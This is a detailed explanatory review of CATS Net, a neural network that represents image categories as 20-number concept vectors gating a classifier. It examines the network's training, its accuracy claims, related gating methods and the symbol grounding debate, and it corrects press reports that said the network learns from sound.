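# CATS Net: a neural network that models how people form, use and share concepts

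## What was built, and what problem is it meant to solve?

CATS Net is an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Researchers in Beijing built it to model how people form and use concepts. It represents each category, such as apples or lifeboats, as a list of numbers, usually 20, which the researchers call a concept vector. Given the "apple" vector and a photograph, the network outputs "yes" if it classifies the photograph as an apple and "no" otherwise. Given the "lifeboat" vector instead, the same network checks the photograph for a lifeboat.

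CATS Net is named after its two modules. The concept-abstraction (CA) module turns a concept vector into control signals. The task-solving (TS) module takes the picture, which a pretrained image network has converted into numbers, and produces the yes or no answer under the influence of those signals. Guo, Chen and colleagues report in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* that the system learns useful vectors, that one network can pass a vector to another, and that the arrangement of the vectors partly matches human judgements and brain activity.

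The article has five authors. Liangxuan Guo, Haoyang Chen and Yang Chen contributed equally, and Yang Chen, Yanchao Bi and Shan Yu supervised. Guo, Yang Chen and Yu are at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Haoyang Chen and Bi are at Peking University's school of psychology. *Nature Computational Science* received the manuscript on 24 May 2025, accepted it on 13 January 2026, and published it online on 19 February and in its May issue. Guo and colleagues had posted a preprint under the same title on 5 January. Wide press coverage began on 26 February with Liu Zhen's *Simulating Human Concept Generation* (Xinhua, 2026). A few days later, Xinhua's *Chinese Researchers Create Neural Network for Modeling Human Concept Formation* (2026) said the network forms concepts from "sight and sound", but its only sensory input is still images.

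Much of the material needed to check the work is public. The code is on GitHub and in the Zenodo archive, the brain-scan data are on the Open Science Framework, and the journal makes the reviewers' reports available. The Institute of Automation holds a Chinese patent on how CATS Net generates concepts. Yang Chen and Yu are the inventors, and the authors declare the patent as a competing interest.

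### Forming a concept and using it

Guo and colleagues start from a point about language that they trace to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. In lectures published in 1916, Saussure separated the signifier, such as a spoken word, from the signified, which is what the word means. By the signified, Saussure meant the idea of the thing, while Guo and colleagues mean the thing itself. People can use the signifier when the thing is absent. Someone who hears "last night's dinner" can recall the table, the food and the company, although the phrase resembles none of them.

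Guo and colleagues say this takes two abilities, one of which they call concept formation. A person has many experiences of dogs, for example, each full of sensory and motor detail, and the brain compresses them into a much smaller description. The researchers cite estimates from psychology and neuroscience that such descriptions have between 20 and several hundred dimensions, meaning separate respects in which one concept can differ from another. A concept vector has 20 numbers, which puts it at the bottom of the human range.

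The other ability is concept understanding, in which the compact description reactivates the rich sensory and motor states it came from, and the person can combine it flexibly with other concepts. The newspaper report *New Neural Network Lets AI Form, Understand and Communicate Concepts Like Humans* (Lu Chengkuan, 2026) illustrates both abilities with one example. A child forms the concept of a dog after seeing a few dogs, and the written word "dog" is then enough to bring one to mind.

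In CATS Net, concept formation is the process that produces the concept vectors. Understanding occurs when a vector enters the CA module and the resulting signals reconfigure the TS module, for example to sort apples from everything else. The authors use a functional criterion, counting it as understanding if a compact description can set up the right circuits for the task.

This is much less than what they describe in people. When the "apple" vector enters the network, the network doesn't produce a picture of an apple, and it gives no answer until someone supplies a photograph. None of the experiments joins two vectors into a compound such as "green apple", although the authors include flexible combination in their own definition. The design does capture the separation of the concept from the sensory material, because the vector exists apart from any picture. A researcher can store, inspect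 or change the vector, or copy it into another network.

### Weights, features and vectors

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing negative results with zero. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −0.2, computes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. A large network contains millions of weights, which hold everything it has learned.

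Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary values and corrects them by error feedback. The network receives a picture for which the right answer is known and produces an answer of its own. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how a small change would have altered the error. Each weight *w* moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

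Here *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. After many thousands of these corrections, the answers become reliable. The rule works for any number that influences the error, not just weights, and CATS Net relies on this to train its concept vectors also.

In a network trained on images, the early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later layers respond to more complex patterns. A late layer outputs a list of features, which are numbers that measure how strongly learned patterns appear in the picture. CATS Net receives 2,048 of these features for each photograph instead of its pixels.

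A vector is a list of numbers, and it also marks a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. Twenty numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can draw, but the arithmetic of distance carries over unchanged. The most familiar measure of the distance between two concept vectors *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₂₀ − *b*₂₀)²]

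and the authors use other measures as well. Distance matters because training can give it a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how this comes about in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Such a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. The concept space of CATS Net, the space of all possible concept vectors, invites the same reading: if "oak tree" lies nearer to "maple tree" than to "bus", the distances reflect something about what the categories have in common.

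The authors argue that image networks learn good representations but store their knowledge across millions of weights, so nobody can easily extract the part about apples and transfer it to another network. They also argue that language models that handle pictures start from words people have already made, and so do not show how a concept could arise from experience. Yang Chen made a stronger claim to Lu, that mainstream AI systems cannot form concepts on their own as people do. This claim about what such systems can do needs more support than the article's narrower remark that they are poor models of how concepts begin.

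### The symbol grounding problem

When Guo and colleagues discuss their results, they raise an older puzzle that underlies the complaint about borrowed words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols using explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes.

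Harnad's illustration is a person who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, so the person never learns what any of them mean. Harnad thought the task hard but perhaps possible for an adult who already has a first language, since code-breakers do something similar by relying on what they know of the world. He thought it impossible for someone with no first language, and he believed a purely symbolic program was in the same position. The puzzle is still standard teaching material. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains it with the word "chair", which can stand in for real chairs in conversation but, as text alone, has no connection to them.

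Harnad's proposed solution closely resembles what CATS Net does. He distinguished between telling things apart and identifying them. To tell two horses apart, a creature only needs to compare something like copies of the images they cast on its retina. Such copies don't help it identify an animal as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. For that, it needs a detector that discards most of the detail and keeps the features that distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn such detectors. The name "horse" would then get its meaning from the detector whose output it is attached to, rather than from other names.

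A concept vector in CATS Net sets up a detector of this sort. It strengthens some features and weakens others so that the network can tell apples from everything else. The vector's values come from pictures rather than definitions. CATS Net has no equivalent of the further stage in Harnad's scheme, in which grounded names combine into descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". That stage lets a person who knows "horse" and "young" learn "foal" without seeing one.

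Researchers disagree about whether contact with pictures is enough for meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that replacing symbols with vectors does not answer Harnad's question, since a vector is also just a set of numbers until something ties it to the world. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the central one is reference, the relation by which an internal state is about a particular kind of thing. On their view, reference depends on the history that connects the internal state to the world, and training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

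The "apple" vector arguably meets that standard. Training repeatedly adjusts it according to whether the network classifies photographs of apples correctly, so apples causally influence the vector, and its use can be correct or mistaken. But people set the criterion for correctness by deciding which photographs count as apples.

### The labelled pictures

Those decisions are contained in two public collections of labelled images. The larger, ImageNet-1k, is a fixed selection of 1,000 categories from a database called ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They took the categories from WordNet, which groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and found candidate photographs by entering the category names into image search engines in several languages. Paid workers on the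 online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each photograph with a definition and voted on whether the photograph contained the object. A photograph was included only if a convincing majority agreed that it did. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled ImageNet over several years, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training pictures, between 732 and 1,300 per category, and 50,000 separate validation pictures, 50 per category. The labels are accurate; Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors. Guo and colleagues trained 30 copies of CATS Net on the training pictures, each from a different random start, and tested them on the validation pictures.

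Two of ImageNet-1k's rules affect what a network can learn from it. First, no category may contain another, so there are 120 dog breeds but no category "dog". A CATS Net trained on it therefore gets a vector for each breed but none for dogs in general. Second, each picture has exactly one label, so a photograph of a lifeboat on a beach that is labeled "lifeboat" counts as a "no" for "seashore".

CIFAR-100 is much smaller. It has 100 categories, mostly everyday ones such as apple, bus, cloud and skyscraper, with 600 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in each. Guo and colleagues used it for the experiments in which they withheld one category from a network and then supplied that category's vector from outside. They had to repeat the training for each of the 100 categories, which is presumably why they chose the smaller collection.

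## How does the network learn a concept and use it to judge a picture?

CATS Net first passes a photograph from either collection through its backbone, ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers. Guo and colleagues downloaded ResNet50's weights from earlier training on ImageNet instead of training it themselves. This matters for judging how far CATS Net can form concepts by itself. The last stage of ResNet50 turns the photograph into 2,048 small maps. Each map is a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for a picture of the usual size, and its values record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Averaging each map gives one number, and these 2,048 numbers are the features. ResNet50 normally has one more layer, which converts the features into scores for 1,000 categories. CATS Net replaces that layer with its own two modules.

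The researchers also tried ViT-B/16, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and relates them to one another. Accuracy was similar, and they kept ResNet50 because it needs less computation.

### Twenty numbers and 2,248 gates

The TS module has three layers of weights. The 2,048 features feed 100 units, those feed another 100, and these feed two output units, one for "yes" and one for "no". After each of the first two layers, the network normalises each unit's values, rescaling them to a standard average and spread, and replaces negative numbers with zero. This module could not do the task on its own, because a photograph of an apple has to produce "yes" under one concept and "no" under another, and nothing in the photograph indicates which concept is in question.

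That information comes from the CA module, which also has three layers. The first expands the 20 numbers of the concept vector to 2,048, the second computes 100 numbers from those, and the third computes another 100. These sizes match the inputs of the three TS layers, and CATS Net multiplies each input by the corresponding number from the CA module, called its gate. The concept vector's 20 numbers therefore set 2,248 gates. The gates don't affect the backbone, so a photograph yields the same 2,048 features whatever the concept.

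Write *x* for the list of inputs to a TS layer and *g* for the list of gates. The gating rule is

*z* = *x* ⊙ *g*

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists element by element. The layer then applies its weights *W* to *z* rather than to *x*. Unit *i* of the layer receives

Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ (*g*ⱼ *x*ⱼ) = Σⱼ (*W*ᵢⱼ *g*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

The two sides differ only in where the brackets stand. On the left the gates rescale the features and the weights stay as they are. On the right the features stay as they are and the gates rescale the weights. For the layer as a whole,

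*W*(*x* ⊙ *g*) = (*W* diag(*g*)) *x*

where diag(*g*) is a square table with the gates along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Choosing a concept therefore amounts to choosing a set of weights. Guo and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the whole stack of layers: a different vector in the CA module is equivalent to a different TS module.

A small example with four features shows the effect. The numbers are invented, and real features rarely have such clear names. The photograph shows an apple with a window in the background.

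| Feature | Value in the photograph | Weight in the TS module | "Apple" gate | "Bus" gate | Effective weight for "apple" | Effective weight for "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round outline | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red skin | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Windows | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

With the "apple" gates, the total is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.6 + 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 6.3. With the "bus" gates, it is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.7. If the network outputs "yes" for any total above 4, it classifies this photograph as an apple and not as a bus. A photograph of a bus, with feature values 1, 1, 3 and 2, gives 3.6 with the "apple" gates and 6.4 with the "bus" gates, so the network classifies it as a bus and not as an apple. The weights in the third column are the same in all four calculations.

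The TS module has about 215,000 weights, so a separate copy for each of 1,000 categories would need 215 million. CATS Net needs far fewer because it has one TS module, a CA module with about 256,000 weights, and 20 numbers per category. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary last layer of ResNet50, which uses 2,048 weights per category. The concept vector is about a hundred times shorter, but it works only with the CA module that expands it.

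It is unclear what values the gates can take. In the Methods, Guo and colleagues write that the CA module uses the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to produce control signals between 0 and 1. But their diagram of the network shows features of 1, 2, 3 and 4 multiplied by gates of −0.3, 1.2, −0.1 and −0.4 to give −0.3, 2.4, −0.3 and −1.6. The diagram may be careless, but it fits the equations in the Methods, which define the gate as the output of the CA weights before normalisation and the sigmoid, when it can still take any value. On this reading, the sigmoid affects only what passes to the next CA layer. The released code would show which version the researchers ran.

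A gate between 0 and 1 can weaken a feature or leave it nearly unchanged, but it can't reverse the feature's effect, because the effective weight *W*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ always has the same sign as *W*ᵢⱼ. With a single layer, a feature that counts towards "yes" for one concept could therefore never count towards "no" for another. Three layers avoid this restriction. Some hidden units can use a feature such as wheels as evidence for "yes" and others can use it as evidence for "no", and the later gates can favour either group. A negative gate reverses a feature's effect directly.

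### Correcting the weights, then the vectors

CATS Net needs triplets of a photograph, a concept vector and the correct answer, but ImageNet only pairs each photograph with a category. Guo and colleagues began by drawing 1,000 random points in the 20-dimensional space and assigning one to each category, so the "lifeboat" vector initially carries no information about lifeboats. They gave half of the photographs the vector of their own category, with "yes" as the correct answer, and the other half the vector of a different category, chosen at random, with "no" as the correct answer.

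The researchers say the "no" half of the triplets keeps training stable. More basically, it stops the network from being right every time just by answering "yes", in which case nothing in training would make the vectors differ from one another.

The measure of error is cross-entropy. The two output units yield a probability *p* for the correct answer, and the error is

*E* = −log *p*

If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.11. At 0.5 the error is 0.69, and at 0.1, a confident mistake, it is 2.30. Guo and colleagues use backpropagation to make the corrections, but unusually, they alternate between two kinds of epoch, each a full pass through the training photographs. In the first, they hold the concept vectors fixed and correct the weights of the two modules. In the second, they hold the weights fixed and correct the vectors. They stopped after five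 epochs, by which time accuracy had levelled off.

It may seem odd that a mistake about a photograph can correct a list of numbers that never came from a photograph. The gates are the link. Since *z*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ*g*ⱼ, the effect of a gate on the error is

∂*E*/∂*g*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · ∂*E*/∂*z*ⱼ

Suppose the network has the "apple" vector and outputs "no" for a photograph of an apple. Some of the features that are strong in this photograph would have raised the "yes" score if their gates had been larger. The formula gives an upward correction for each of those gates, in proportion to the feature's strength. If a feature is absent, *x*ⱼ is zero and its gate gets no correction. Backpropagation then carries the corrections through the CA weights to the 20 numbers of the vector. These are too few to make every correction separately, so the vector shifts towards the compromise that reduces the error most. Over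 many photographs of apples and other things, these shifts add up to a vector that suits apples in general.

Training corrects a vector only on triplets that contain it. With 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 categories, each vector appears in about 640 "yes" triplets and 640 "no" triplets per epoch. Training corrects the weights on every photograph, and they must work for all 1,000 categories.

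During both kinds of epoch, the researchers also add noise by shifting each of the 20 numbers by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 every time the network uses a vector. They leave the noise out at test time. They found that training with noise makes the network better at telling categories apart, probably because it has to give the correct answer for a whole neighbourhood of points around each vector. The 20 shifts combine into a displacement of about 0.26 on average, so two categories whose vectors are much closer together than that become hard to tell apart during training, and reducing the resulting error moves the vectors apart.

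Guo and colleagues found comparable accuracy when they corrected the weights and vectors together instead of alternating between them. They prefer to alternate because it makes it easier to interpret how the network learns concepts, and because it shows that the network can learn vectors separately from weights. They use that separation to add a category to a finished network.

### A new concept from two pictures

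Once the modules work, a new category needs only a new vector. The researchers freeze all the weights, place a vector at a random point, and let backpropagation move that vector alone. In the most demanding version of the procedure they use just two photographs of the new category and one photograph from each of 99 categories that the network has already learned. The error has three parts:

*L* = *L*_CE(new picture, "yes") + *α* · *L*_CE(old picture, "no") + *β* · *L*_rep

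Here *L*_CE is the cross-entropy described earlier. The first term is large if the vector fails on the two new photographs. The second term is large if the vector also makes the network output "yes" for old categories, and it counts for half as much because *α* = 0.5. Without the second term, training could produce a vector that makes the network output "yes" to everything.

The last term keeps the new vector, *C*, away from the old ones, *C*ᵢ:

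*L*_rep = Σᵢ exp(−|*C*ᵢ − *C*|² / *τ*)

Guo and colleagues call this the repelling loss. An old vector at the same point as the new one adds 1 to the sum. With *τ* set to 0.01, an old vector at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.37, one at 0.2 adds 0.018, and one at 0.3 adds practically nothing. The repulsion therefore has a very short range, and it is also weak, because *β* is only 0.001. Placing the new vector exactly on an old one raises the total error by 0.001, while a single photograph classified correctly with 90 per cent confidence contributes about 0.1. The term can nudge the new vector off the exact position of an old one, but it does little to arrange the concept space, and the new vector's final position depends almost entirely on the photographs.

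Two photographs would normally be far too few to train a network, but here training only has to set the 20 numbers in the new vector, and the 99 photographs of other things help. The modules have also learned from many categories which combinations of gates are useful, and the new vector can only choose among the combinations that the CA module can produce. This helps when the new category resembles the old ones, but limits the network when the new category depends on a distinction that none of the old ones needed.

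Guo and colleagues describe learning a vector from two pictures as a test of learning from few examples, but they report no accuracy for it, so it is hard to say how well these vectors work. They mainly use the procedure to produce vectors for other parts of the study. Starting from different random points, they generate 96 extra vectors for each category to train the module that translates one network's vectors into another's. Learning vectors for a frozen network also lets them compare CATS Net with brain scans, since the people in the scanner looked at 95 objects for which the networks had no vectors yet.

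### What an accuracy of 0.96 means

Before training, the 30 ImageNet-1k networks had an accuracy close to 0.5, the level of guessing. After training, their accuracy on the validation photographs ranged from 0.86 for the hardest category to 1.00 for the easiest. The paper reports that networks with fixed random vectors reached 0.944 and that learnable vectors improved on that by 0.019, which puts the average after training at about 0.96.

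The 96 per cent figure is the share of yes/no answers that are correct, not the share of photographs in which the network can name the object. Naming an object would require trying all 1,000 vectors on the photograph to see which ones produce a "yes". Suppose the network wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the photographs that belong to a concept and wrongly accepts 4 per cent of those that don't. For one photograph, the correct vector would very probably produce a "yes", but the other 999 would produce about 40 false ones (999 × 0.04), so only about one "yes" in 41 would be correct.

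If CATS Net errs at the same rate on photographs that match a vector and those that don't, testing one vector on the whole validation set would find 48 of the 50 photographs in its category, but also accept about 2,000 of the 49,950 others. A search for lifeboats in a large archive would therefore return mostly photographs of other things. There would be fewer wrong matches if the network's errors are mostly wrong rejections, and more if they are mostly wrong acceptances. Guo and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately.

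Another difficulty is that most of the "no" cases are easy. The wrong vector comes from a category chosen at random, which usually has little in common with the photograph. ImageNet-1k has 120 dog breeds, so for the vector of any one breed, only 119 of the 999 other categories, about 12 per cent, are dogs. A vector that accepted every dog and rejected everything else couldn't tell one breed from another. Yet on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, it would be right on all the "yes" cases and 88 per cent of the "no" cases, for an accuracy of 0.94. That is barely below the average for the trained networks. The breed vectors may well be much more precise than this, but a yes/no accuracy of 0.94 or 0.96 can't establish it. A test in which every "no" case came from a closely related category would show how fine the distinctions are.

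Ordinary classifiers face a harder test because they must pick one category out of 1,000. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on features from ResNet152, a deeper relative of ResNet50, and it picked the correct ImageNet category 78 per cent of the time. This score isn't directly comparable with CATS Net's 0.96, because guessing would score 0.1 per cent on the 1,000-way test and 50 per cent on the yes/no test. CATS Net could be scored on the same scale by running all 1,000 vectors on each photograph and taking the one with the highest "yes" score, but Guo and colleagues don't report that figure.

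The researchers offer some evidence that the gates select relevant parts of a picture. They adapted Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which regions of a photograph influence a network's output. For each of the 2,048 maps from the backbone, the method computes how much the "yes" score would change if the values in the map changed. The researchers multiply that number by the gate for the map's feature and use the product to weight the map. They then add up the weighted maps, discard negative values and stretch the result over the photograph. In their examples, which use the concepts "lifeboat", "seashore" and "tench" (a freshwater fish), the highlighted region of the same photograph changes with the concept.

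These heat maps illustrate the mechanism but are only modest evidence for it, because they are selected examples and Guo and colleagues don't measure how often the highlighted region coincides with the object. The formula may also exaggerate the gate's effect. The "yes" score depends on a map only through its gated feature, so the rate of change already includes the gate, and multiplying by the gate again counts it twice. A feature with a gate of 0.5 would then have a quarter of the influence of one with a gate of 1, rather than half.

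### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers also built variants of CATS Net that differ from the main version in one or two respects. They trained five networks of each variant and compared them with 30 of the main version. The most informative variants concern the concept vectors. In one, the vectors keep their random starting values, and training changes only the weights. In another, the researchers used word vectors from the fastText library, compressed from 300 numbers to 20, and also kept them fixed during training.

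| Concept vectors (20 numbers each) | Layers in each module | Average yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 3 | about 0.963 |
| Random, never changed | 3 | 0.944 |
| Word vectors, never changed | 3 | about 0.935 |
| Learnable | 1 | 0.954 |
| Random, never changed | 1 | 0.793 |

The accuracy of the three-layer networks doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that learnable vectors and learnable modules are equally critical. Learnable vectors reduce the error rate from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent, a real improvement, but a network with arbitrary vectors still does the task well. In such a network, a vector is only a label, and the weights of the modules must hold everything particular to apples or lifeboats. The distances between the vectors mean nothing, because the vectors were chosen at random. The case for learnable vectors therefore depends mainly on what their arrangement reveals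 and whether a vector can carry knowledge to another network, and only slightly on accuracy.

In the one-layer networks, accuracy rises from 0.793 with fixed random concept vectors to 0.954 with trainable ones, and the structure of the CA module suggests why. The only gates in these networks are those on the 2,048 features, and the CA module computes each gate from the concept vector with just 20 weights. Those 20 weights have to produce a suitable gate for 1,000 categories. Random vectors put similar categories far apart and may put unrelated ones close together, so no choice of 20 weights works well for every category. Training can move categories that need similar gates closer together, so that the same few weights suffice. This is the best evidence that training puts useful information into the vectors themselves, because the one-layer module has so few weights in which to store it.

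Although word vectors reflect meaning, the networks that used them were slightly less accurate than those that used random vectors. Guo and colleagues treat both as fixed spaces that force the network to compensate. Word vectors plausibly did worse because they place similar categories close together, which makes similar breeds or similar tools harder to separate, whereas random vectors are spread more evenly. Random vectors can work for categories that appear in training because the network only needs a distinct label for each one. They would be useless for judging a held-out category from its vector alone, because the vector would have to carry information about what the category means.

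Another comparison used one-hot codes, which give each category a list of 1,000 numbers, all zeros except for a single 1 in the category's own position. Learnable vectors of 100 numbers beat these codes by 0.0043. The reported *p*-value, 0.0079, is the smallest this comparison can give (2 divided by 252, the number of ways to split ten networks into two groups of five), so every one of the five networks with learnable vectors seems to have done better than every one with one-hot codes. The difference is reliable but tiny, and it concerns vectors of 100 numbers rather than the 20 of the main version.

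There is also a reason not to expect a large difference. Guo and colleagues class one-hot codes as a fixed concept space, but when a code with a single 1 enters the CA module, it selects one column of 2,048 learnable weights that no other category uses. So a one-hot network also learns a list of numbers for each category, but the list is much longer and is stored among the network's weights. The researchers also make a better argument against one-hot codes, based on their structure. Every code is equally far from every other, so the codes can't represent that an oak is more like a maple than like a bus. Adding a category also requires a longer code for all the categories and new weights to read it.

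The other variants made little difference. Guo and colleagues tried vectors of 10, 20 and 100 numbers and chose 20 as the best balance between compactness and capacity. With learnable vectors, modules of one, three and five layers reached comparable accuracy. The researchers write once that these tests validated their settings as optimal, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The tests show that the design tolerates a wide range of settings, which is more reassuring for a model of this kind because it means the results don't depend on a lucky choice.

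### Earlier networks with the same mechanism

The idea of steering one network with a second input is older than CATS Net, and part of it comes from the same laboratory. Yang Chen and Yu co-wrote the 2018 paper by Zeng and colleagues that Guo and colleagues name as their inspiration. Zeng and colleagues modeled their system on the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that helps animals respond to the same thing differently as their goals change. They placed a module between a pretrained image network and a classifier, and fed the module both the features of a face and a signal for the current task. They trained the system on 40 questions in sequence about the same set of faces, such as whether a face is male or female. A single classifier did almost as well as 40 separate ones. The system needed about 20 examples to reach its best accuracy at telling male from female faces.

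Zeng and colleagues used random task signals that never changed, similar to the random vectors in the comparison above. They chose these signals to show that their system works with any code. CATS Net learns its signals instead. Their module also rotated the features geometrically to change their representation without distorting their content, while CATS Net rescales each feature separately.

Rescaling features one by one is a standard technique as well. In its general form, which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, introduced, a separate input determines two numbers for every feature *F*, a factor *γ* and a shift *β*:

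FiLM(*F*) = *γF* + *β*

In FiLM, the separate input was a question in English about a computer-generated scene, such as how many green objects are the same size as a certain green block. One network processed the question and produced the factors and shifts, which altered how another network processed the picture. The combined system answered 97.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people. The gating in CATS Net uses factors but no shifts. If the gates stay between 0 and 1, they also can't amplify or reverse a feature, as FiLM can.

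Other networks had already multiplied features by factors between 0 and 1, as Perez and colleagues point out. One was the squeeze-and-excitation network, which won the ImageNet competition in 2017. It computes the factors from the picture, so it can emphasise what stands out in a photograph of a lifeboat on a beach, but a user can't make it emphasise the beach. CATS Net instead computes the factors from the concept vector, independently of the picture.

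Research on continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones, also uses gating. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, lists gating a network's units differently for each task as one established method, and notes that it often assumes the network always has a clear indication of which task it faces. The same assumption applies to CATS Net, because someone has to supply the "apple" vector before the network can look for apples. Nothing in the design chooses a concept based on the picture, whereas a person can recognize an apple without first being asked about apples.

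CATS Net learns a new concept from a few pictures in much the same way as textual inversion, a 2022 technique for programs that generate pictures from text. In textual inversion, the user supplies three to five pictures of something the program has no word for, such as a particular toy. Training leaves all the program's weights unchanged and adjusts only one new word vector until the program can use it to produce that toy. The user can then put the new word into ordinary sentences to generate pictures of the toy in new settings. In CATS Net, the learned vector controls a judgement about a picture rather than the generation of one.

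CATS Net uses these parts in a new way. FiLM's conditioning input starts from English words, Zeng and colleagues used arbitrary signals, and textual inversion adds a word to an existing human vocabulary. Guo and colleagues start each category with a random vector, adjust it only through the yes/no task, and keep it small enough to copy and compare. Only the labels and the pretrained features connect the resulting vectors to human categories.

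## Did it form concepts by itself, from sight and sound?

CATS Net learned its concept vectors from still images only, and people's labels determined which categories it learned. But some press coverage in late February and early March 2026 gave the impression that the network also hears and comes up with its own concepts.

### How sound entered the story

The earliest report correctly mentioned only sight. On 26 February Liu wrote for Xinhua's Chinese service that the network compresses complex visual information into concept vectors. Lu also described visual input a day or two later, but added that the system generates new concepts by interacting with its environment. On 1 March Cui Xingyi (2026), in *New Neural Network Successfully Developed*, wrote in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that AI could now extract concepts by itself from what it has seen and heard. Xinhua's English report of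 3 March used the phrase "raw sensory data like sight and sound", and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) ran the same text that day.

Journalists abroad then reworded the English version. Shah (2026) changed the phrase to "unprocessed sensory data, such as images and sounds" in *China develops AI neural network that mimics human thought*, for the Pakistani channel ARY News. BOL News called the system "capable of abstract thought" in the headline of *CATS Net*.

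Cui and Xinhua then describe only the processing of pictures. The phrase about hearing may have started as a remark about people, since Cui also writes that the human brain distils complicated scenes and sounds into simple concepts. Guo and colleagues also use broad terms in their article, such as "raw sensory experience" and "sensorimotor experience", which covers all the senses and bodily movement.

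Their experiments are much narrower. The networks received photographs from ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-100, object pictures from the THINGS database, and the 95 object pictures from the brain-scan study. The only speech came from the volunteers in the scanner, who named each picture aloud, and no network received it. The experiments also involved no movement, because the network only outputs "yes" or "no". Guo and colleagues propose combining vision, hearing and language in future work.

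CATS Net learns from a fixed collection of photographs, each paired with a correct answer, so Lu's remark about interaction also needs correcting. The network can't turn an object over, look behind it or request another example. Only the error feedback it receives after each answer resembles interaction.

### How raw was the data?

CATS Net works only on features that ResNet50 has extracted from a picture, not on the picture itself. The researchers used ResNet50 with PyTorch's IMAGENET1K_V1 weights. According to PyTorch's documentation, this version sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k. CATS Net then learned those same 1,000 categories as concepts. ResNet50's earlier training, which used the correct label for every photograph, had therefore already shaped the features to separate lifeboats from the other categories.

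Most of the learning in the combined system took place at that earlier stage. CATS Net keeps about 23.5 million of ResNet50's 25,557,032 adjustable numbers and discards the 2,049,000 in the last layer. The weights of its own two modules and the 1,000 concept vectors add about 490,000, or 2 per cent of the combined total.

PyTorch's accuracy figures make it possible to estimate how ResNet50 would do on the yes/no test without any concept vectors. The correct category is ResNet50's first choice for 76.13 per cent of the validation photographs, and it is among the top five choices for 92.86 per cent. Suppose ResNet50 answers "yes" to a concept whenever that category is among its top five. It would then be right on 92.9 per cent of the "yes" cases. For any photograph, about four of the 999 wrong categories are also in the top five, so a wrong category chosen at random would get a false "yes"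 only 0.4 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, the accuracy would be

(0.929 + 0.996) / 2 ≈ 0.962

CATS Net averages about 0.963. With a longer shortlist, ResNet50 would probably score higher, since each extra place lowers accuracy on the "no" cases by only a tenth of a percentage point. The high accuracy on ImageNet-1k shows that 20 numbers per category, with two small shared modules, can preserve most of what the backbone had learned from labels. Given this comparison, it is not evidence that CATS Net learned to recognise anything its backbone could not.

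A little algebra shows what the vectors may be preserving. The discarded layer gives category *k* a score by weighting the features:

Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *x*ⱼ

Now take the researchers' one-layer variant, and suppose that it does not squeeze the gates between 0 and 1. Each gate is then a weighted sum of the concept vector's 20 numbers, and the "yes" score minus the "no" score works out, apart from a constant, as

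Σₘ *c*ₘ (Σⱼ *P*ₘⱼ *x*ⱼ)

where *c*₁ to *c*₂₀ are the numbers in the concept vector and *P* is a table of weights that all the categories share. The network boils the photograph down to 20 mixtures of its features, and the concept vector determines how much each mixture counts for or against "yes". On this reading, a concept vector is a compressed substitute for one category's row of weights in the old classifier. The one-layer variant scored 0.954, so this simple arrangement is enough for most of the accuracy.

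The researchers also tested a second backbone, ViT-B/16, but they used IMAGENET1K_V1 weights for it too. Both backbones had therefore learned from the same labels, so the test doesn't show whether the labels were necessary. The researchers report no version of CATS Net with a backbone trained without labels.

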